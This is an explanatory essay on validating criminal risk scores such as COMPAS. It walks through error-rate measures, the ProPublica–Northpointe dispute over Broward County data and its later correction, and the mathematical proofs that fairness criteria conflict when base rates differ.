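# What the dispute over criminal risk scores teaches about validating opaque decision systems

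## Risk scores in criminal courts and the terms used to judge them

A risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event. In criminal justice, the event is usually a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed court date. The practice is about a century old. Recht (2025) cites parole prediction studies from the 1920s in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Judges now see scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial, and again in the reports that probation services prepare before sentencing. Parole boards consult them about early release, and probation departments use them to decide how closely to supervise a person and what treatment to offer.

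Few automated decision systems have had as much outside scrutiny as criminal risk scores. Much of it followed *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which reported racial disparities in the errors of a tool called COMPAS. The tool's maker disputed the analysis. The evidence gathered since then bears on the wider problem of how to validate an opaque system, one whose workings the affected person or an outside checker cannot follow.

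### How a score reaches the judge

COMPAS is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. It has 137 items, requires an interview and takes an hour to complete, according to a US Justice Department fact sheet, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is free and far shorter. It uses nine factors covering age, criminal record, the current charge and past court attendance, and four American states have adopted it statewide for pretrial decisions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts run the tool. OxRec, developed at Oxford University, has 13 multiple-choice questions. Dutch probation services began using it in 2018 to advise prosecutors and judges, according to the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism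 Tool)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. In February 2026 the register changed the tool's status from "in use" to "in development".

Most of these tools calculate risk by adding up points, although people often call them AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, concluded that most deployed tools use older statistical methods. They could identify only one that uses advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. OASys, the main tool in England and Wales, also uses weighted scoring, and McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, class it as actuarial rather than AI. Probation services there use newer AI for clerical work, including a transcription tool that summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026.

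Additive scoring is easy to follow in outline. The designers look through past records for facts that went together with reoffending, give each fact a weight according to how strong the link was, multiply and add. For COMPAS's scale of violent recidivism (recidivism means offending again), Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives a formula with five inputs, which amounts to this:

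score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

The two minus signs have a large effect on the score. The guide describes a man of 51, first arrested at 33, with five earlier arrests for assault, weapons and other violent offences. He is in the third of ten risk bands. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, with the rest of his record unchanged, he would be in the eighth.

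Those bands are deciles of a norm group, a reference population of offenders ranked by raw sum from lowest to highest and cut into ten parts of roughly equal size. The raw sum runs from about −4 to 2 on this scale and means nothing to a reader by itself, so the software reports which decile it falls in. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The agency that buys the software can choose the norm group, and the guide warns that a decile is meaningful only relative to that group. Someone in a low decile of a very violent group does not necessarily have a low risk of violence.

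Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the trial court ordered a presentence report. According to *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on his later appeal, the report included a COMPAS assessment based on his criminal file and an interview. Three bars showed his risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism on a scale of one to ten, and all three were high. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person should go to prison. The prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment.

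Other tools give judges different outputs. PSA software produces separate scores for failure to appear and for a new arrest, plus a flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate them by hand. Local officials write a matrix that links the scores to suggested release conditions. OxRec gives percentages and a category. For violent reoffending within two years, "high" begins at 30%, so even if the percentages are right, about seven in ten people at the bottom of the "high" band will not commit a recorded violent offence in that time. On a COMPAS chart, "high" means the top three-tenths of a norm group, whatever share of those people reoffends.

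### What the error rates measure

To illustrate the statistical terms, suppose a court releases 1,000 people, all scored by a tool, and researchers check two years later who has been arrested again. The threshold is the score above which a person counts as higher risk.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Labelled low risk | 100 | 500 | 600 |
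| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Five measures come straight out of this table.

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the whole group with the predicted outcome | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| False positive rate | Among people not rearrested, the share labelled higher risk | 200 / 700 = 29% |
| False negative rate | Among people rearrested, the share labelled low risk | 100 / 300 = 33% |
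| Positive predictive value | Among people labelled higher risk, the share rearrested | 200 / 400 = 50% |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that proved correct | 700 / 1,000 = 70% |

The same 200 people, labelled higher risk and never rearrested, count as errors in two of these measures, but the denominators differ. Someone who will not be rearrested has a 29% chance of being labelled higher risk, which is the false positive rate. A judge who sees a higher-risk label should expect it to be wrong half the time, because the positive predictive value is 50%. Both numbers are correct, and much of the argument about fairness comes from people comparing groups on one or the other. Predictive parity means that positive predictive value is equal across groups. Error rate balance means that false positive rates and false negative rates are each equal across groups.

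Accuracy is the worst of the five measures, though it is the one most people use. In the example, a clerk who ignored the tool and marked all 1,000 people low risk would also be right 700 times, even though the tool does separate people by risk: half of its higher-risk group were rearrested, against 17% of its low-risk group. The problem grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is accurate more than 95% of the time. If the outcome is instead a violent arrest with a base rate of 5%, and the tool keeps the error rates in the table, it marks as higher risk 33 of the 50 people who are arrested for violence and 271 of the 950 who are not. Its accuracy is 71%, against 95% for marking everyone low risk, and its positive predictive value drops from 50% to 11%. Angwin and colleagues found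 that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to commit one. When the outcome is rare, a tool that sorts people reasonably well can still produce a figure that low.

All of these numbers except the base rate change with the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the 100 people the tool missed but also flags more of the 500 it had correctly left unflagged. Data can show how many more people are wrongly flagged for each additional person caught, but not how many needless detentions one prevented crime is worth, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative. Officials make that choice, often in a one-page table. The Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*, for the American federal prison tool, starts "high" risk of violence at 32 points for men and 18 for women.

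Researchers who want a measure that does not depend on the threshold usually report the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 300 × 700 = 210,000 such pairs. The reoffender has the higher label in 100,000 of them and the lower label in 20,000, and the two are tied in the other 90,000. Counting each tie as half gives 145,000 / 210,000, or 0.69. That counts as "modest to moderate" accuracy under Northpointe's guide.

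AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. Halving every predicted probability would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, though every percentage would then be wrong. Checking calibration would reveal the error. A tool is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates, so that about 30% of people given a 30% risk reoffend. It is calibrated within groups if this holds for each group separately. An information sheet from Fresno County, California, lists an 89% success rate for a PSA appearance score of 1. That figure is calibrated if about 89 in 100 people with that score come to court. However, a tool can be calibrated without ranking people any better than chance. If it gave all 1,000 people in the example a risk of 30%, it would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5.

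Validation reports can blur the difference between ranking and calibration. New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, checked COMPAS scores for 16,303 people who began probation in 2009 and found that rearrest rates rose with each decile. This is good evidence that the scores rank people by risk of rearrest. Establishing calibration also requires comparing predicted rates with observed ones, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report measures of calibration.

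The data have two further problems that no choice of measure removes. The first, label bias, is the error that arises because the records contain arrests or convictions, while the outcome of interest is crime. Many crimes never reach the police, and the chance of an arrest depends partly on where the police spend their time. The second, selective labels, is that outcomes exist only for people who were released. The invented court released everyone, but a real court detains some people, often for reasons that no database records, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

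### Secrecy, complexity and neglect

Tools are opaque for different reasons, which call for different remedies. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps details of it as trade secrets. The maker's guide lists the five inputs to the violence scale but shows each weight only as the letter w. At a hearing in Loomis's case, his expert witness testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared a person with the reference population, or even whether that population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Publishing the withheld details would remove most of this opacity, since anyone can check a sum of five terms.

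Complexity is harder to fix than secrecy. The Pennsylvania parole system uses a random forest, which combines the output of many decision trees. A defendant could have the complete model and still be unable to say why it produced their score. Most tools in use are additive, so complexity has so far mattered less in criminal courts than people might expect from the word "algorithm".

OxRec's questions are on a public website, its Dutch validation study is free to download, and its results go to the person assessed as well as to the judge. This openness made an audit (an examination by someone other than those who built or run the system) possible, but it did not lead anyone to do one. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that inspectors found the formulas for suspects and for convicted people had been swapped since 2018, in a system that handles some 44,000 cases a year.

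### What validation has to establish

Even if the formula is public and the software runs it correctly, whether a court should use the tool is still open. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide this into three questions: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than the person it advises, and whether its use improves decisions.

Their notation helps show why these differ. A tool's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and past convictions. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is information about the case that the tool lacks, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. The decision, D, may also depend on aims other than prediction, such as retribution.

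A validation study compares f(X) with what happened. The AUC of 0.69 in the example shows that the invented tool beats guessing, but the relevant comparison is with a judge. Whether the tool beats a judge depends on how much the judge gains from U and loses to ε, and a study of the tool alone doesn't measure either.

Even a tool that predicts more accurately than a judge may not improve decisions, because the judge can depart from its scores, which is called an override. Say an unaided judge would predict correctly for 650 of the 1,000 people and the tool for 700. The judge now sees the scores, follows them in 900 cases and overrides them in 100. If the tool was right in 75 of those 100 cases, the total falls to 650, no better than the judge alone. If it was wrong in 75 of them, the total rises to 750, better than either the judge or the tool alone. Overrides are part of the design, and Northpointe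 says in its guide that it expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Whether overrides improve accuracy depends on how well the people using the tool choose which cases to override.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the three questions to the phases of drug trials, a parallel they take from a 2018 study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Testing whether a tool predicts at all corresponds to the earliest phases, which establish that a drug is basically safe. Comparing the tool with judges corresponds to Phase 2, where researchers test the drug against a placebo or the best current treatment. Studying what happens in court once judges have the scores corresponds to Phase 3, which measures the drug's effect on the outcomes that matter to patients. A drug can pass one phase and fail the next, but the later failure does not undo the earlier result. Similarly,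 if scores change nothing in court, the tool may still predict well and the judges may be ignoring it.

The parallel is weaker in one respect, because a drug acts directly on the body, whereas a score acts only through a person who is free to disregard it. The last phase therefore matters even more here than in medicine. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the COMPAS scores had only corroborated other findings, and that the sentence would have been the same without them. Courts adopted risk scores before that phase had been carried out. Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998, but according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the first randomised field trial of any risk score's effect on judges appeared in print in 2023.

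## The dispute over COMPAS scores in Broward County

Before 2016 few people had checked whether risk scores treated racial groups alike. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 tools used in the United States and found that most had one or two American validation studies, often by the people who had built the tool. Desmarais could find no substantial research on racial bias. Angwin and colleagues, who cite the review, were reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. They decided to test for racial bias themselves in Broward County, Florida, where the sheriff's office had adopted COMPAS in 2008 instead of building another jail. The office scored nearly everyone soon after arrest and gave the scores to the judges who decided on pretrial release.

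### How ProPublica built its data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain scores from the sheriff's office for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates led to some false matches. The reporters found errors in 15 of 400 randomly sampled cases (3.75%).

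Next they defined recidivism as a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years of the score, a window they took from Northpointe's guide. They included misdemeanours but excluded traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for crimes that predated the score. In this dispute, "reoffended" therefore means that the county recorded a new arrest.

The reporters treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk" and meant to remove everyone with less than two years of follow-up. Of the 7,214 people who remained, 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

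| Black defendants | Labelled low risk | Labelled higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

| White defendants | Labelled low risk | Labelled higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| Reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

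ProPublica calculated error rates separately for defendants who reoffended and those who did not. Among those who did not, COMPAS had labelled 805 of 1,795 Black defendants higher risk, a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, with 461 of 966 white reoffenders labelled low risk (48%), compared with 532 of 1,901 Black reoffenders (28%). The scores for violent crime showed a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

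### Northpointe's reply

In July 2016 Northpointe published a 37-page rebuttal based on the same data. Its summary, *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and faults the reporters for using statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates. Northpointe instead calculated the share of defendants labelled higher risk who did not reoffend. That share was slightly higher for white defendants (349 of 854, or 41%) than for Black defendants (805 of 2,174, or 37%), so by this measure the tool was wrong slightly more often about white defendants.

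The company also argued that the scores ranked people equally well in both groups, and the counts support this. Using only the low and higher labels, the AUC is 0.64 for both Black and white defendants. The full ten-point scale does better. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a September 2016 paper by the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reports an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, a difference easily explained by chance.

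All these percentages come from the same eight counts, so neither side could refute the other by recalculating them. *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (Hamilton, 2019) traced the opposite verdicts to the choice of measure. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Mathematicians have since proved that when such base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both sides' measures at once.

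### Which technical objections hold up

Much of the argument was about method, and here it is often possible to say who was right.

Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflated the false positive rates. Doing so raises the rates, but it didn't create the disparity. ProPublica replied that the company's own guide says medium and high scores both "garner more interest from supervision agencies", and that a stricter threshold made the disparity starker. Flores and colleagues' own tables confirm the second point, though they present the tables as a criticism of ProPublica. In their smaller sample of 5,278 people, the false positive rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants with medium and high scores combined, and 14% and 5% with only high scores counted. The gap in percentage points shrank, but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black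 defendants went from about twice to about three times as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk.

Northpointe had a better case against the labels in ProPublica's table. The row labelled "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" gave 23.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for African American defendants. Most readers would take that to mean that 44.9% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk did not reoffend. The true figure is 37%, and for white defendants it is 41%, so that reading gets both the size and the direction of the difference wrong. ProPublica denied any confusion, but its reporters made the same mistake in their general reply to the company, writing that only 349 of the 1,488 white defendants "categorized as higher risk" had no new arrest. The 1,488 were the white defendants who did not reoffend, while COMPAS had categorised 854 white defendants in total as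 higher risk.

A related slip concerns likelihood ratios. This ratio divides the share of reoffenders who have the higher-risk label by the share of non-reoffenders who have it, and it comes to 1.61 for Black and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. That doesn't follow, because the ratio says how far the label should move the odds, and the two groups start from different odds:

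Black defendants: (1,901 / 1,795) × 1.61 = 1.70, or a 63% chance of reoffending

White defendants: (966 / 1,488) × 2.23 = 1.45, or a 59% chance

ProPublica's own tables show that a high-risk label gives a judge more information about a white defendant than about a Black defendant, but that Black defendants with the label are still slightly more likely to be arrested again than white defendants with it.

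ProPublica's regression is harder to judge. It tested whether race was linked to higher scores after accounting for other differences. ProPublica used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome, in this case a medium or high score. The factors were race, age, gender, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended in the next two years. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure applies to the model's reference case, a man between 25 and 45 who was charged with a felony and had no prior offences and no later arrest. By the published coefficients, such a man has an 18% chance of a higher score if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

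Flores and colleagues objected that scores come before reoffending, so the reporters had apparently confused cause and effect. This objection is weak, because a false positive rate is also calculated by starting from what people later did and checking how the tool had labelled them, and ProPublica pointed out that its model was never meant to predict who would reoffend. The more serious problem is that a later arrest is a poor measure of how risky someone was when scored. Among 100 people who each have a 60% chance of arrest, about 40 will not be arrested, and the regression treats those 40 like people who never posed much risk. If one group contains more such people, its members will tend to have higher scores than others with the same later record, even if the tool estimates every risk exactly right. Controlling for age and prior offences removes only part of this effect. The 45% could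 therefore reflect bias in the scoring, a difference in risk, or both.

Flores and colleagues ran the regression in the usual direction, predicting arrest from the score. Without the score in the model, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants of the same age and gender. Adding the score reduced that ratio to 1.09, which is not statistically significant. The two groups also had fairly similar arrest rates within each risk category.

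| COMPAS category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

This is good evidence that a given score meant roughly the same chance of arrest for either group, though a six-point gap in the low category is not trivial. Flores and colleagues went further and said they had found no racial bias. They based this conclusion on the definition in the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. COMPAS more or less meets that standard, but their own tables also show the gap in false positive rates.

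They also argued that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, so a study of pretrial defendants tested the tool on the wrong population, which they called "sufficient grounds to discredit" the work. But Broward County was using those scales on pretrial defendants, so finding out how the tool performed there requires testing it on them, although a bad result would be weak evidence about its performance in probation. The sheriff's office had commissioned a study from Florida State University, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010). According to Angwin and colleagues, the university's researchers judged the tool equally accurate across races but did not examine whether it classified the races differently.

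Flores and colleagues were right in their other objection, which was to ProPublica's separate analysis of time to arrest. ProPublica found that a high score multiplied the risk of reoffending by 3.61 for white defendants and 2.99 for Black defendants, and concluded that the score worked differently for the two groups. The p-value for the difference was 0.0578, which misses even the conventional cutoff of 0.05 in a sample of more than 10,000 people. The reporters should not have drawn that conclusion, but their main finding does not depend on it.

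ProPublica stood by the story. In its general reply, it accepted that more Black defendants should be expected to have higher scores, given their higher arrest rate, but said the tool exaggerated the difference. The higher-risk group included 59% of Black defendants, although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% did. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the size of the higher-risk group depends on the threshold. If the group includes only defendants with high scores, it contains 27% of Black and 11% of white defendants, according to the tables in Flores and colleagues. Both figures are far below the shares who reoffended.

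By August the two sides were also using "bias" to mean different things. On the code-sharing site GitHub, abegong (2016) told Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters, that Larson had never defined the word, and asked whether he meant that the scores were statistically off for Black defendants or unfair in some other sense. Larson told him to look more closely at the published articles.

### An error both sides missed

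Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates people were scored and found that the two-year file included people it should have excluded.

The records stopped on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. Among people scored after that date, the reporters kept those who had reoffended and left out those who had not. Leaving out the second group was correct, since they could still reoffend within their two years. But it meant that all 998 people in the file scored after 1 April 2014 were reoffenders. Removing them cuts the number of reoffenders from 3,251 to 2,253 and the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

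Barenstein's corrected counts make it possible to work out which of the disputed figures survive.

| Measure | Black, 2016 | Black, corrected | White, 2016 | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Labelled higher risk, did not reoffend | 37% | 45% | 41% | 51% |
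| Labelled low risk, reoffended | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

The correction cannot change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and it removes only reoffenders. The false negative rates barely changed, since the 998 people removed had much the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. The AUC stayed almost the same for the same reason. ProPublica's error therefore did not undermine its central finding.

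Northpointe's figures did not hold up after the correction. The shares of people labelled higher risk who had no new arrest within two years rise from 37% and 41% to 45% and 51%, or about half. The company had relied on the measure most affected by the mistake, and neither its statisticians nor Flores and colleagues noticed. The correction also lowers ProPublica's figure for the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, from 61% to 52%. Its claim that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk no longer holds, because COMPAS labelled 32% of them higher risk and 30% reoffended.

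Barenstein could find the error only because ProPublica had published its data, which by then was perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Other faults in the files have lasted longer. Barenstein also noted that a smaller file on violent crime, with 4,743 people, leaves out those whose only new arrests were for non-violent offences. It should include them as people who committed no new violent crime. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses a ProPublica dataset of that size and gives a base rate of 17.3% for violent recidivism, compared with 11.4% in ProPublica's own table for violent crime, which covers 6,454 people.

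### What the records could not answer

The reporters established the pattern of errors without seeing Northpointe's secret formula, by using names to match scores with later arrests. These records provide very little evidence about why the pattern arose. COMPAS does not ask about race, but Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that it was hard to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out lowers accuracy. The disparity could come from those items, from real differences in offending, or from police arresting people in one group more readily for the same conduct, and the two tables of counts are consistent with any of these explanations. Researchers later worked on one part of this problem by trying to reconstruct the formula from the data.

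The records also don't show how judges used the scores. People with higher scores were detained slightly longer before trial, but Angwin and colleagues cautioned that they may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the county's release hearings, said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. In one case, two teenagers had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and Hurley raised their bonds from the recommended $0 to $1,000 each. COMPAS had rated one of them high risk and the other medium. Hurley could not recall whether the scores had influenced him, and no court file would show whether they had.

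*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a later analysis of the Broward data, warns that findings from a single county may not generalise. Some probably do, since *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.68 for the Broward scores, in line with studies of COMPAS elsewhere. Error rates are less likely to generalise because they also depend on which norm group an agency picks, where it sets the threshold and whom the police arrest. Checking them in another county would require counts of labels and outcomes by race, but New York's evaluation of its probation scores did not examine race.

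## Proofs that fairness measures conflict, and the case for each measure

By the autumn of 2016, separate groups of researchers had proved that, given Broward's unequal base rates, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. The proofs need only school algebra. They settle less than people often suppose, and philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists still disagree about which inequality matters.

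### The identity behind the Broward dispute

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the equation that relates the two sides' measures. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR (the false negative rate) of these and correctly labels the other pN × (1 − FNR) higher risk.

A share PPV (the positive predictive value) of all higher-risk labels are correct. For every correct label there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which makes the number of false positives pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

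FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any procedure that sorts people into two categories, including a judge's intuition. The term p/(1 − p) is the group's odds of reoffending, which the toolmaker can't control. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different odds, their false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as the odds.

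In ProPublica's file the base rates were 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, which makes the odds 1.06 and 0.65. Suppose a tool had a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.374 for both groups, values close to the averages for the whole file. Then:

Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.64 × 0.626 = 0.42

White defendants: 0.65 × 0.64 × 0.626 = 0.26

A tool that had the same results for both groups on those two measures would still have a 16-percentage-point gap in its false positive rates. The gap ProPublica found was larger, about 21 points, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

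The designer can choose which measure differs between the groups. Each row below fixes two measures for both groups and uses the identity to calculate the third.

| Equal for both groups | Forced to differ | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 61%, FNR 37.4% | False positive rate | 42% | 26% |
| PPV 61%, FPR 30% | False negative rate | 56% | 28% |
| FPR 30%, FNR 37.4% | Positive predictive value | 69% | 58% |

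ProPublica's criticism implies that error rates should be equal for Black and white defendants. If they were, a higher-risk label would be wrong for 42% of the white defendants who received it and 31% of the Black defendants who did. Northpointe could then have complained of bias against white defendants.

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, illustrate the same problem with invented parole data. Half of their 1,000 women fail on parole, and the tool has false positive and false negative rates of 40%. For the men, they double the number who fail and change nothing else. The error rates stay at 40%, but 57% of the men predicted to succeed fail, compared with 40% of the women predicted to succeed. Retuning the tool so that predictions of success are equally reliable for both sexes cuts the men's false negative rate to 20%, which makes the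 error rates unequal.

### The same conflict in the scores themselves

Chouldechova's identity concerns labels at a single threshold. Someone might hope to escape it by giving judges the probabilities and dropping the labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed off that route. They set three conditions for a score that is meant to be a probability:

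- Calibration within groups: every score matches the observed rate of reoffending in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal false negative and false positive rates from labels to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

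For the proof, let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, since each set of people with the same score contains just the share of reoffenders that the score predicts. Splitting that average into its two parts gives px + (1 − p)y = p, or

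y(1 − p) = p(1 − x)

If x is 1, y must be 0, and prediction is perfect. If x is below 1, dividing both sides gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups. The right side is the odds of reoffending, so if the groups have different base rates, the equation cannot hold for both.

With the Broward base rates, if reoffenders in each group averaged a score of 0.6, calibration would require non-reoffenders to average 0.42 in one group and 0.26 in the other. This holds whether a formula or a panel of judges produces the scores, and whether or not the scorer knows anyone's race.

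Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold even approximately only if base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. The smaller the permitted error, the closer they must be. By the equation, bringing the average scores of the two groups of non-reoffenders within one percentage point of each other at the Broward base rates, with exact calibration, would require reoffenders to average a score of about 0.975, far above what any tool for predicting arrests achieves.

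A designer can still settle for a condition weaker than calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets but which can coexist with equal error rates. However, a score that meets Spanning and has equal error rates is not calibrated in both groups, so a judge could not read "30%" the same way for everyone.

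Calibration also differs from predictive parity, although writers on COMPAS often treat them as the same. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can have positive predictive values that differ between groups, because the higher-risk label covers everyone above the threshold, and one group may have more people far above it.

### What the proofs leave open

The theorems prove that some gap must exist, but the gap can be trivial. If the base rates were 41% and 39%, and reoffenders in both groups averaged 0.6, the average scores of non-reoffenders would differ by about two points. The large gap in Broward came from a large difference in recorded base rates and the tool's moderate accuracy.

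Equal base rates would not guarantee equal error rates either. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, using two simulated populations with the same average risk but different spreads of risk. For a simpler example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 people and a base rate of 30%, and the tool estimates every person's risk exactly.

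| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 500 people at 10%, 500 at 50% | 500 people at 20%, 500 at 40% |
| False positive rate, threshold 30% | 250 / 700 = 36% | 300 / 700 = 43% |
| False negative rate, threshold 30% | 50 / 300 = 17% | 100 / 300 = 33% |
| False positive rate, threshold 45% | 250 / 700 = 36% | 0 / 700 = 0% |
| False negative rate, threshold 45% | 50 / 300 = 17% | 300 / 300 = 100% |

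At a threshold of 30%, group B suffers more of both kinds of error because its members are harder to tell apart. Raising the threshold to 45% removes all of B's false positives and none of A's. In both cases the estimates are perfect and the two groups face the same threshold. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone above or below the threshold, so it is a poor guide to where the threshold is. An auditor who knows only that one group has a higher false positive rate cannot tell whether the tool is biased or whether risk is spread differently in that group.

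The proofs also take the base rates as given. In Broward these are rates of recorded arrest, so label bias may account for part of the difference in p, and a tool calibrated for arrests may be miscalibrated for offences. The same algebra applies to the true rates of offending, but these are unknown.

The proofs and measures in this section don't settle whether courts should use a score at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, about how one person fares relative to another, from non-comparative ones. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Even if a score equalised every measure, a person could still object to the state jailing people for what they might do, or to a process that a defendant cannot understand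 or challenge.

Calling the conflict between calibration and equal false positive rates a "trade-off" assumes that both are worth having. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) disputes that assumption and argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues start from the decision to detain or release a defendant and work back to the score. Let r be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the harm of detention, measured as the number of prevented violent crimes that would offset it. Detaining someone has an expected net benefit of r − c, so it is worthwhile when r is above c. If c is 0.3, detaining someone with a 40% risk gains 0.1, and detaining someone with a 20% risk loses 0.1. The calculation does not depend on race, so the best rule is one threshold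 for everyone. This rule also has moral appeal because it treats people who pose the same risk the same way.

They then proved that if officials require equal detention rates or equal false positive rates across races, the rule that prevents the most crime still uses thresholds. In practice, however, it needs a different threshold for each race. A court might then release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant who poses the same risk. In the United States, such a rule would probably face the strictest form of constitutional review.

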